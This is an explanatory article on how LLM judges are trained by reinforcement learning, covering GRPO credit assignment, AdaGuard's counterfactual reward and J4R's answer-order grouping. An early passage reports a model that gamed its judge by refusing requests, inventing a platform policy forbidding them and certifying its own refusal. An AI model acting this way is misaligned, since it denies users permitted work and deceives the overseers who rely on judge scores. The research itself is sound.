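# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning of LLM judges: finding which reasoning tokens earned the verdict's reward

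## How LLM judges are trained, and why one reward for a whole trace says little

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other language models. It reads a request and one or more answers, writes out its reasoning (the trace), and ends with a decision (the verdict). Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks and to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A program can compute the reward for arithmetic or code, but no such program exists for a short story or a piece of advice, so developers often use a judge instead.

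Judges come in two forms. A pairwise judge compares two answers and names the better one. A pointwise judge reads a single answer and gives it a score or a label, such as 7 out of 9 or "this violates the policy". Labels for pairwise judges are easier to collect, because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score either one. But pairwise verdicts sometimes flip when the two answers swap places, a problem pointwise judges can't have. Pairwise judging is also slow when it supplies the rewards for training another model, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training a model with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one.

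Experiments by Liu and colleagues also show that a blind spot in a judge can become the main thing another model learns, even if it might lower the judge's test accuracy by only a point or two. They trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train other models. One of those models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and rewarded by a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, learned to refuse the user's request, make up a platform policy that forbade exactly that request, and add a note certifying that the refusal was correct. The small judge gave these outputs nearly the highest possible scores. gpt-oss-120b also rated them highly, and it still missed the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this behavior. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge, the Llama-based model beat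 Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

### The standard recipe

Three systems from 2025 established the common approach to training judges by reinforcement learning. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to score two answers from 1 to 10. The reward is +2 if the scores rank the answers correctly and −1.5 if they do not, with smaller terms for exact scores, a decisive margin and correct formatting. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 75.1 on PandaLM, a benchmark with human labels, compared with 72.5 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

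*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) first trained a model to imitate 707 carefully chosen reasoning traces, then rewarded it with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It also added a penalty for bad formatting and a term for how strongly the judge preferred the winner. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) used 22,000 synthetic training pairs, each made by generating a good answer and a deliberately worse one, so that the right verdict was known from the start. It also used rewards of 1 and 0, with an additional reward for reaching the correct verdict in both orders of the answers. On JudgeBench, a hard set of answer pairs, J1's training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 32.3% to 42.0% and a 70-billion-parameter one from 48.6% to 60.0%.

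Apart from checks on format, every term in these three reward functions depends on the scores or verdict at the end. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant approach in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* and describe its simplest form. Each training example contains a request, two answers and a label showing which answer is better. The judge produces a trace and a verdict, which together make up one rollout. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. This is an outcome reward, meaning that the content of the trace affects it only through the verdict. A wrong verdict receives 0 whether the judge made its mistake in choosing its criteria or in applying them.

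The usual algorithm for turning these rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect at each point. GRPO drops that network. It samples several rollouts for the same example and compares each with the others:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

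Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used groups of eight rollouts. If six of the eight reach the correct verdict, the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. The eight advantages sum to zero, so each wrong rollout, being rarer, has an advantage three times as large in magnitude. If seven of the eight were correct, the one wrong rollout would have an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that example.

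The algorithm then adjusts the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in each rollout, given its context. It raises the probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and some versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed to the verdict. In the group above, the sentence where the judge found the decisive flaw in answer B gets +0.58, and so do a sentence where it got a fact wrong and the sentence "now let me look at the second answer".

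### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The same scheme has worked well for training models to solve mathematics problems. A correct answer to a hard problem is good evidence of correct reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) measures the strength of this evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to correct ones. This is about 10 bits for a competition problem whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but 1 bit for a pairwise verdict.

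A judge can earn a one-bit reward by luck. Suppose it misreads both answers and gives a verdict unrelated to which one is better. If the labels are balanced between A and B, that verdict is still correct half the time. When it is, the trace gets the same reward as a careful one, and GRPO makes all the tokens in the flawed trace more likely.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often judges reach correct verdicts with flawed reasons. It compared judges' stated reasons with those that human annotators had given for the same pairs, and found flawed reasons in 20–30% of mainstream judges' correct verdicts. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 26%, but two others were above that range: 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, correct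 answers with flawed reasoning were very rare for every model.

These figures may be somewhat too high. The test counts a reason as flawed if it does not resemble the annotator's, so a sound point that the annotator never wrote down counts against the judge. On 49 hand-labelled examples, the strongest model's comparisons agreed with the human label between 80% and 94% of the time, depending on the measure of resemblance. The contrast with mathematics is large even with a generous allowance for such errors. The unreliable rewards are mostly the positive ones. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed reasons, so a negative reward usually lands on a trace that did contain a mistake.

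*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example. A user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts prefer answer B, mainly because answer A never names the product and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose B, so an outcome reward gives both traces a reward of 1. But o3 gives three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gives none of them. It prefers B because B uses emoji and describes its ads as under 100 characters, which o3-mini accepts without counting. Across a larger set of comparisons, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with human reasons was almost 50% lower. The paper also found that this agreement declines when a judge is trained on outcomes alone. A reward that required good reasons as well as the right verdict reversed the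 decline, raising agreement from 25% to 37%.

### What a single token contributed

To do better than one number for the whole trace, one needs to say what a part of the trace is worth. The usual answer starts from the prefix, meaning the trace up to some point. The prefix value is the probability that the judge will reach the correct verdict if it carries on from there. One can estimate it by letting the judge continue many times from the same point and counting the correct verdicts. The credit of a token is the change it makes:

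credit of token t = V(t) − V(t−1)

Here V(t) is the prefix value after t tokens, and V(0) is the value before the judge writes anything. The credit for a whole sentence is likewise the value after the sentence minus the value before it.

Pang and Wang prove, as a lemma, that the credits along a trace sum to the reward minus the starting value, V(0). In the sum, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V(T) − V(0), where T is the last token. The verdict is known by then, so V(T) equals the reward, 1 or 0.

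Here is an invented trace with a starting value of 0.75, as in the group above. The correct verdict is A.

| What the judge writes | Prefix value afterwards | Credit | GRPO advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the user's request | 0.75 | 0.00 | +0.58 |
| Claims, wrongly, that A gives a false date | 0.45 | −0.30 | +0.58 |
| Checks the date again and withdraws the claim | 0.80 | +0.35 | +0.58 |
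| Points out that B ignores the length limit | 0.95 | +0.15 | +0.58 |
| Gives the verdict: A | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.58 |

The credits sum to 0.25, which is 1 − 0.75. Dividing this by the group's standard deviation of 0.433 gives 0.58, the GRPO advantage. So GRPO gets the total right, up to the error in using the group's mean to estimate V(0), but it then assigns the whole total to every token. Training on this trace therefore reinforces the false claim about the date as strongly as its correction, and the judge learns to make the error as well as to correct it.

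Prefix value measures the chance of a correct verdict, not whether the reasoning is sound. If B happens to be the better answer, "B is longer, so it is probably better" raises the prefix value and earns positive credit. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, raise the same objection to methods that label a reasoning step as good because some continuation from it reaches the right answer. The objection is especially strong for judges, because even a thoroughly confused judge has about an even chance of a correct verdict. Token credit can locate the sentence that moved the verdict towards the label, but redistributing a verdict-only reward across tokens cannot directly show whether that sentence was a good reason.

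### The case for leaving credit uniform

J1's results show that judges trained with one reward per trace improve, even though the table suggests that this assigns credit crudely. They improve because the errors in credit cancel. Pang and Wang prove that, for large groups, the expected GRPO update points in the same direction as the update from exact token credit.

At any position in the trace, the text that follows a token varies from rollout to rollout, and averaging the final reward over those continuations gives V(t), the prefix value just after the token. The value just before the token, V(t−1), is the same whichever token comes next, so it adds the same constant to the credit of every possible next token. This constant has no average effect, because the options' probabilities must sum to one and a push in favour of all of them cancels out. Subtracting it leaves V(t) − V(t−1), the token's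 own credit. The average update therefore uses this credit, multiplied by a common scaling factor of one divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, or about 2.3 in the worked group.

In the invented trace, each token of the false claim about the date gets +0.58. But in other rollouts the same claim will go uncorrected and lead to a wrong verdict, and each of its tokens will get −1.73. Over enough rollouts, the claim's average is negative, as it should be.

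The proof leaves out the clipping rule and the drift penalty, and the experiments use a 7-billion-parameter model that solves string puzzles, not a judge. Still, the argument requires only a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, which a verdict can supply. A more serious concern is that an update that is right on average for the training problems may reinforce habits that do not carry over to others. In the experiments, training on outcomes taught the model to work backwards through a puzzle step by step, which it did in 85% of its traces on familiar problems. On three harder sets of puzzles, that share fell below 50% as the model resorted to brute-force guessing, and accuracy on the most unfamiliar set was 6%.

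Judges, too, can learn to check individual steps from a reward on the final verdict alone. Fan and colleagues trained a judge that reads a mathematical solution, writes a trace, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct. The reward depended only on that verdict, not on the step labels, and every token shared it. Yet on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. A sister model without the long thinking phase rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Rollouts that checked the steps properly reached the right verdict more often, so GRPO reinforced them without a separate reward for the steps.

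Their theory also sets out when this should work. They derive a lower bound on the information that the trace contains about which steps are valid, given what the model has already encoded before it starts to reason. The bound has three terms:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step's validity is known

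In mathematics the last term is close to zero, because a solution whose steps are all valid is nearly always correct. The bound weakens if a shortcut reveals the outcome before any reasoning, or if the steps only loosely determine the outcome. Results on AgentProcessBench, which poses a similar task for AI agents that use tools, are consistent with this. The average gains were between 2.5 and 5.4 points, and one of the three models got worse on one of the four subsets.

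Both problems seem likely to arise when judging preferences. Length, formatting and emoji are shortcuts of this kind. One answer can also be better than another despite several flaws, so a judge that has correctly identified every flaw may still have to decide how much each one matters. The success with mathematical solutions is good evidence that uniform credit can work for a judge, but it comes from the setting where, according to the theory, uniform credit should work best.

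### How much noise is left

The equivalence holds for averages over many rollouts, but training uses few. According to Pang and Wang, the error from a finite group is on the order of one over the square root of the group's size, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

Suppose a group has eight rollouts, and at some point the judge is equally likely to write either of two sentences. The prefix value is 0.80 after the better sentence and 0.70 after the worse one, and four rollouts contain each. The better sentence then collects more correct verdicts than the worse one in 47% of such groups, the same number in 31%, and fewer in 22%. In that last 22%, the update favours the worse sentence, even though a difference of ten percentage points is sizeable. The same eight rewards also have to determine the credit for every other choice in the traces. Exact token credit would get the sign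 right every time, but no one has exact prefix values. Estimating them takes extra computation, which a method for finer credit has to justify because it could have gone into larger groups.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers, from January 2024 to the end of July 2026, on credit assignment for language models, the problem of dividing a reward among the tokens or steps that led to it. Of these, 56 propose new methods: 21 for models that reason through a problem in a single output, 31 for agents that act over many turns or for a mixture of the two, and 4 for groups of agents. The other 13 supply related tools. Some methods sample fresh continuations from the middle of a trace, some remove a step and measure the loss, and some train a separate model to score each step.

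The survey has no category for training judges. When it discusses them, they are usually the source of the credit. A judge rates each turn of a tool-using agent, or a model criticises its own steps, and those ratings become rewards for the model being trained. The difficulties Zhang emphasises also differ from those of training a judge. In Zhang's account, uniform credit works reasonably well for a single output of a thousand to ten thousand tokens but breaks down for agents whose records run to hundreds of thousands. Judges' traces are at the short end of that range. The most thorough reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 982 tokens on average. So length is probably not the reason credit is hard to assign in a judge's trace, and a method that helps an agent through a hundred turns may do little about a verdict that is right half the time by chance.

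## Judging again without reasoning: the AdaGuard guardrail

The most direct way to find out how a reasoning trace affected a verdict is to have the judge decide the same case again without reasoning. If the first verdict was right and the second is wrong, the reasoning may have made the difference. This comparison is counterfactual because it changes whether the judge reasons and keeps everything else fixed. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a judge's reward. The judge, developed at the US bank Capital One, is a guardrail, a model that screens what users send to an AI application. It reads a user's message and a list of policies, which can change with every request, and gives a separate verdict of "violation" or "compliance" for each policy.

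The prompt sets one of three modes. With reasoning off, AdaGuard writes only the verdicts. With reasoning on, it analyses the message once and then, for each policy, writes out what the policy requires and whether the message breaks it. In the automatic mode, it analyses the message, labels each policy as high or low difficulty for this message, and reasons further only about those it labelled high.

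The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of all three modes. This nearly eliminated reasoning in the automatic mode. The version built on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google, reasoned about only 0.4% of policies. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the judge when reasoning is worthwhile, using a variant of GRPO with 16 rollouts per example and about six policies per message.

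### The five-cell reward

Each rollout contains a verdict on every policy, and the correctness reward scores them one at a time. If the judge labels a policy low and skips the reasoning, a correct verdict scores +1 and a wrong one −0.5. If it labels the policy high and reasons, the training program runs the current judge again on the same message and policy with reasoning off. It then checks both verdicts against the correct one:

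| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong (reasoning fixed it) | +1.5 |
| Wrong | Right (reasoning broke it) | −1.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Right, on a hard pair | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy pair | +0.8 |

A pair here is one message with one policy. Before training, three other models each judged the pair 32 times, and it counts as hard if any of them gave its more common verdict less than 85% of the time. Because the label measures only how consistent each model's verdicts are, a pair that all three consistently get wrong counts as easy. That is one reason the +1.5 does not depend on the difficulty label. If the judge fails without reasoning and succeeds with it, reasoning was apparently useful, even if the pair is labeled easy.

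Without the counterfactual, a verdict reached by reasoning would score +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The extra cells are meant to separate reasoning that helped from reasoning that was redundant or harmful.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also rates the quality of the reasoning, and its rating multiplies the score. Good reasoning can raise the +1.5 to +2.25, and bad reasoning can cut it to +0.75. Good reasoning cannot raise the score of a verdict that was right both ways or soften the penalty for a wrong one. Otherwise the judge could earn more by writing a polished analysis of an obvious case than by getting it right.

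### Results

Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the Gemma version on five public safety benchmarks and on their own test set, which uses policies from categories absent from training.

| Mode | Average F1, all six sets | F1, unseen policies | Output tokens | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 89.3 | 86.6 | 116 | 2.64 s |
| Reasoning on | 89.7 | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.55 s |
| Automatic | 90.3 | 88.2 | 669 | 7.45 s |

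The automatic mode does at least as well as constant reasoning with 37% fewer tokens. But the three modes' average scores are within a point of each other, and direct verdicts use only about a sixth of the automatic mode's tokens. These scores also count a message as a violation if it breaks any listed policy, which can hide mistakes about individual policies. Reasoning helps much more on the hard pairs when each policy is scored separately. For a second version of AdaGuard, built on Nemotron Nano 4B, reasoning raised F1 on these pairs from 21.8 to 44.9, and the automatic mode reached 44.8.

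To isolate the effect of the five-cell reward, the researchers trained four versions from the same Gemma checkpoint, with and without the five cells and with and without the quality rating. Both versions without the five cells soon reasoned on nearly every policy and scored about 80 in per-policy F1. With the five cells alone, the judge reasoned on roughly 25% of policies and scored 78.1, about two points lower. Adding the quality rating raised these figures to roughly 37% and 80.0. The five-cell reward therefore made reasoning selective, but there is no sign that it made the verdicts more accurate.

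A separate reward term for the decision to reason helps explain why the judge otherwise reasons about everything. It gives +1 whenever the judge labels a policy high and reasons in full, even if the pair is easy. Skipping also scores +1 on an easy pair but −1.5 on a hard one, so a judge that always reasons gets the full +1 without risking the penalty. The five cells instead favor skipping on easy pairs that the judge always gets right, where reasoning scores +0.8 and skipping scores +1.

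That push comes from the 0.2 discount, which relies on a difficulty label that exists before training. A simpler rule could subtract 0.2 from the reward for every correct verdict reached by reasoning on an easy pair, and might keep reasoning selective without a second verdict. The experiment removed all five cells together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depended on the counterfactual.

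### The luck in a single sample

A single second verdict is weak evidence that a pair belongs in the "fixed" or "broke" cell. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on some pair, with or without reasoning, and the two verdicts are independent draws. The judge is then right both ways in 64% of cases and wrong both ways in 4%. It lands in the "fixed" and "broke" cells 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time each, so almost a third of its scores would record an effect of reasoning that does not exist.

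On validation data near the end of training, reasoning fixed about 23% and broke about 17% of the verdicts that the Gemma version reasoned about. For the Nemotron version, the figures were 20% and 18%. Luck adds equally to both percentages, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate of the average benefit, which was six percentage points for Gemma and two for Nemotron. The individual percentages are much harder to interpret. A judge with a 76% chance of being right on each pair with reasoning, and a 70% chance without it, would also produce 23% and 17%, even though reasoning would not reliably fix or break its verdict on any pair.

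A little algebra shows what the second verdict can teach. Let b be the probability that the judge is right without reasoning on a given hard pair. Leaving out the quality rating, the average scores are:

right after reasoning: 1.5(1 − b) + 1.0b = 1.5 − 0.5b

wrong after reasoning: −0.75(1 − b) − 1.25b = −0.75 − 0.5b

On hard pairs the difference is 2.25 whatever b is, because the judge produces the second verdict without a trace, so that verdict cannot depend on the trace it wrote the first time. Two rollouts that reason to the right verdict on the same hard pair may score 1.5 and 1.0, but only because their second verdicts happened to differ. On easy pairs the difference is 2.25 − 0.2b, so it depends only slightly on b.

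The second verdict therefore gives almost no information about which of several traces was better. Its information is in the −0.5b term, which lowers the score of all reasoning on pairs that the judge usually gets right without reasoning. This term affects whether the judge reasons. That fits the experiment, where the five cells changed how often the judge reasoned but did not improve its accuracy.

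If all 16 rollouts reason about a policy, the program already samples 16 second verdicts, but it scores each rollout against only its own. Scoring every rollout against the average of the 16 would remove some of the noise without changing the expected scores or requiring more samples. Even so, measuring a six-point benefit on a single pair with a standard error of three points would take about 350 verdicts with reasoning and as many without.

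The sampling settings may also introduce a bias. The paper says the second verdict uses the same settings as the rollout, but it lists a temperature of 0.3 for the second verdict and 0.9 for rollouts. A lower temperature makes the more likely verdict even more likely. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time at 0.9, with or without reasoning. At 0.3, its direct verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The judge would then land in the "broke" cell about 20% of the time and in the "fixed" cell about 1%, and the reward would penalise reasoning because it was sampled more randomly. The 23% and 17% don't have this problem, because validation also used a temperature of 0.3.

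Research on models that answer factual questions, rather than on judges, suggests that repeated sampling matters. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning corrected 11.74% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a trivia benchmark and made 7.50% wrong. Its method, MARGO, puts six rollouts with reasoning and two without into the same GRPO group. Each rollout's reward is compared with the average of all eight, so if the direct answers do better, every reasoning trace looks worse by comparison.

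This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks to 25.5%, compared with 23.3% after ordinary GRPO on the same questions. But Wang and colleagues had chosen those questions by sampling six answers with reasoning and six without for each one, and keeping only questions with a large gap in the number correct. For the smaller model, either all six answers with reasoning and none without had to be correct, or the answers without reasoning had to include at least five more correct ones. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave an average of 22.9%, compared with 22.8% for the untrained model. The comparison helped on questions where the researchers already had good evidence that reasoning made a difference.

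### Where the credit goes

AdaGuard averages its correctness reward over all the policies in a rollout, weighting violations and compliances equally. The average loses much of the information about how reasoning affected each verdict, even if those effects are estimated perfectly. For example, suppose a harmless message complies with all six policies on the list. The judge reasons about two of them, fixing one verdict (+1.5) and breaking the other (−1.25), and correctly skips the remaining four (+1 each). The average is 4.25/6, or 0.71. If the group's average is 0.9, the correctness reward makes every token in this rollout less likely, including the reasoning that fixed a verdict.

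Training separately scales this reward, the format reward and the reward for the decision to reason, then combines them into the rollout's final advantage, which every token still shares.

With only one policy on the list, the credit would still go to the reasoning as a whole. In a single trace, the judge might misread the message, correct itself, find the clause that decides the verdict and then check it three more times. If the verdict without reasoning was wrong, all of these steps get credit for correcting it. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar issue in problem-solving models. Their successful rollouts contain more rechecking of answers already reached, and the shared advantage can reinforce that rechecking too. Locating the decisive step would require changing it while keeping what came before it.

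The block also includes AdaGuard's opening analysis of the message. In automatic mode, AdaGuard writes this analysis before it decides which policies need reasoning, but with reasoning off it skips the analysis too. A "fixed" verdict may therefore be correct because of this analysis, which the judge would have written even if it had labelled the policy low.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), another guard model with almost the same name, gives the analysis a third of the training weight and the verdict two thirds, regardless of their lengths. After each token, a second network predicts the final reward, and tokens that move the prediction in the direction of the rollout's advantage get somewhat more weight. Feng and colleagues do not claim that these weights measure what a token caused, and they report no experiment that isolates the effect of the weighting.

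If judging again without reasoning mainly shows whether reasoning was worthwhile, it makes sense to assign its credit to the token that decides whether to reason. *CounterRoute* (Jiao, Fetahu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that solve problems and follow instructions, again not for judges. It samples four answers with reasoning and four without, and uses the difference in average reward to train only the first token, which determines whether the model reasons. Ordinary GRPO trains the rest of each answer, comparing the answer only with others in the same mode.

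When Jiao and colleagues spread the credit for the choice over the whole answer, average accuracy fell from 77.4% to 51.8%, and answers grew from about 1,000 words to 2,600. Spreading the credit also gave the choice more total weight in longer answers, so misplaced credit may not explain the entire drop. When they trained the first token with ordinary GRPO credit, accuracy barely changed, at 77.5%, but the model reasoned every time instead of 69% of the time. As with AdaGuard, the counterfactual made reasoning selective without improving accuracy. AdaGuard's counterpart to that first token is the high or low label it writes for each policy, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues did not test applying the counterfactual credit only to that label.

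## Swapping the order of the two answers: the J4R judge

AdaGuard computes its reward by turning off the judge's reasoning on an unchanged case. Another approach is to keep the judge the same and change a detail of the case that shouldn't affect the verdict. For a pairwise judge, the obvious detail to change is the order of the two answers. If the verdict depends on the order, part of the judge's reward has come from the order rather than from its reasoning.

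Researchers call this dependence position bias, and it can be very large even in judges trained to reason. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such judge, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a set of instruction-following answers in one order and 29.6 in another. The bias can also favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries, choosing whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first both times in only one. The bias is worst when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and those are the pairs where a judge's reasoning matters most.

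Ordinary GRPO has trouble removing a firm habit of this kind. If a judge always picks the first answer, the rollouts in a group are either all right or all wrong, so the judge learns nothing from them. The training data can also strengthen the habit. If the better answer comes first in 60% of the pairs, picking the first answer when unsure earns more reward on average than guessing at random, and GRPO will reinforce it.

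### One group for both orders

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, propose a version of GRPO in which the two orders share a group. The method, from Salesforce, is called Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because it treats the two prompts as the same starting point. For each pair, the judge produces 16 rollouts with the answers in one order and 16 with them swapped. The correct label changes from A to B with the swap, so a correct verdict names the same answer in both. Each rollout's advantage is then the sum of two terms:

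advantage = (reward − mean of all 32) / standard deviation of all 32 + (reward − mean of the 16 in the same order) / standard deviation of those 16

The first term compares a rollout with rollouts from both orders, and the second is ordinary GRPO applied to each order separately. The update adjusts each rollout's tokens given the prompt that produced them, so it never treats a trace written for one order as a response to the other.

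The table shows the advantages for two invented judges. One always picks the first answer. The other usually does, so it is right in 14 of 16 rollouts when the better answer comes first but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second.

| Judge | Better answer | Verdict | Separate groups | Joint group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks first | First | Right (16) | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Always picks first | Second | Wrong (16) | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
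| Leans to first | First | Right (14) | +0.38 | +0.88 | +1.26 |
| Leans to first | First | Wrong (2) | −2.65 | −1.13 | −3.78 |
| Leans to first | Second | Right (4) | +1.73 | +0.88 | +2.61 |
| Leans to first | Second | Wrong (12) | −0.58 | −1.13 | −1.71 |

If a judge always picks the first answer, grouping its rollouts separately by order gives no signal. A joint group penalises the habit when the first answer is worse and rewards it when the first answer is better. These updates cancel out, so favouring a position brings no net reward. To follow both updates, the judge has to respond to where the better answer is, since that is what differs between the prompts. Xu and colleagues explain that comparing rollouts across orders teaches the judge that the orders are equivalent.

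That explanation probably gives the joint term too much credit. Within one order, switching from the separate average to the joint one shifts every rollout's advantage by the same amount, which has no average effect on the update, for the reason given earlier in Pang and Wang's proof. The average update depends on the gap in advantage between right and wrong verdicts in the same order. For the leaning judge, when the better answer comes second, this gap is 2.31 with separate groups and 2.02 with the joint group. Separate groups give a larger gap (3.02) to the order the judge already handles well. The joint term weights the two orders equally, but it does not add a new penalty for position bias.

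The same applies to the judge that always picks the first answer. A penalty of −1 on all 16 traces makes them less likely, but most of the probability moves to other traces that also pick the first answer. If the judge very occasionally picks the second, then with separate groups it learns nothing from most pairs and a lot from the rare group with one correct verdict, where that verdict gets an advantage of +3.87. Joint grouping spreads the learning over more groups and makes each one noisier.

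### What J4R learned

The J4R judge has 7 billion parameters. Its main version started from CompassJudger-7B, a model already trained as a judge. Xu and colleagues built about 10,000 training pairs by sampling answers to mathematics problems and logical reading-comprehension questions from three models, then pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with 0.5 added or subtracted for formatting.

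They also built a benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs of answers to questions with known answers. The pairs include 598 that require several linked inferences, 260 on mathematics, 300 on specialist subjects and 325 on everyday reasoning, such as cause and effect. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, chosen to be close in length. GPT-4o wrote most of them. A judge scores on a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so guessing at random would give 25% and always picking the first answer would give zero.

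J4R scored 45.0%, up from 37.7% before training. OpenAI's o1 scored 73.1%. The benchmark partly resembles J4R's training data, because 289 of its pairs come from the validation set of a reading-comprehension collection that also supplied some of that data.

The paper's headline comparison has J4R beating GPT-4o by 6.7% on the average of three benchmarks, 50.35 to 47.18. The 47.18 appears to be a mistake. GPT-4o's three scores average 48.80, and the average only drops to 47.18 if GPT-4o-mini's score on ReasoningJudgeBench replaces GPT-4o's. The real lead is about 1.5 points, or 3%. All of it comes from JudgeBench, where J4R scored 56.9 and GPT-4o scored 50.3. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on ReasoningJudgeBench (45.3 to 45.0) and on the third benchmark, PPE (50.9 to 49.1).

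The comparison with plain GRPO is more informative about the method. Xu and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same pairs in several ways, then measured how often the judge was right in both orders and how often it chose the same answer in both, right or wrong. When the two verdicts disagree, exactly one is right, so the accuracy of a single verdict, averaged over the two orders, is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share on which the verdicts disagree. The last column below applies this formula to results from ReasoningJudgeBench.

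| Training | Right in both orders | Same answer in both | Right in a single order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 68.6 | 53.4 |
| GRPO, one order per pair, labels balanced | 41.3 | 75.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, both orders in separate groups | 38.8 | 71.6 | 53.0 |
| The same, with twice the training time | 42.0 | 78.0 | 53.0 |
| Joint term only | 38.0 | 68.6 | 53.7 |
| EIS-GRPO, both terms | 45.0 | 80.5 | 54.8 |

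EIS-GRPO clearly makes the judge more consistent. It beats balanced GRPO by five points on consistency for the same training time, and still beats GRPO on both orders after twice the training. But it barely improves the judge's accuracy in a single order, which rose 1.4 points to 54.8%. That gain is about the size of the sampling error on 1,483 pairs, and 54.8% is not far above chance. GPT-4o scores 58.5% by the same formula. J4R matches it on the official score mainly because J4R's verdict changes less often when the answers are swapped.

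The pattern on JudgeBench is similar. Consistency rose from 68.9% to 81.1% and the official score from 49.1% to 56.9%, while accuracy in a single order rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%. Of the pairs the judge decided consistently, it got 71% right before training and 70% after. The higher consistency is still useful to a developer who runs every pair in both orders and discards the disagreements, because more pairs remain at about the same accuracy. It matters much less to someone who asks for one verdict per pair.

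It is harder to explain why the joint term fails on its own. Xu and colleagues argue that a correct verdict in the judge's weaker order gets too small an advantage because its reward is barely above the joint average. In their example, its advantage is +0.29 with the joint group and +1.73 with separate groups. But the joint group also lowers the advantage of a wrong verdict in that order, from −0.58 to −1.23, so the gap between correct and wrong verdicts is 1.52 instead of 2.31. That should slow learning down, not stop it. It is also not obvious why adding this term to ordinary GRPO should help so much when it does nothing alone. One possible reason is that the updates are larger. If the judge does equally well in both orders, the sum is about twice the GRPO advantage, and no run controls for this.

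Chance may also play a part. With 24 rollouts per pair instead of 32, EIS-GRPO scored 40.7% on ReasoningJudgeBench, which is lower than balanced GRPO scored with 32. With 16 rollouts, EIS-GRPO scored 40.9%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs large groups. But its score rose by more than four points between 24 and 32 rollouts and then fell slightly at 64, and differences between training runs could equally explain this.

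### Paying only for agreement

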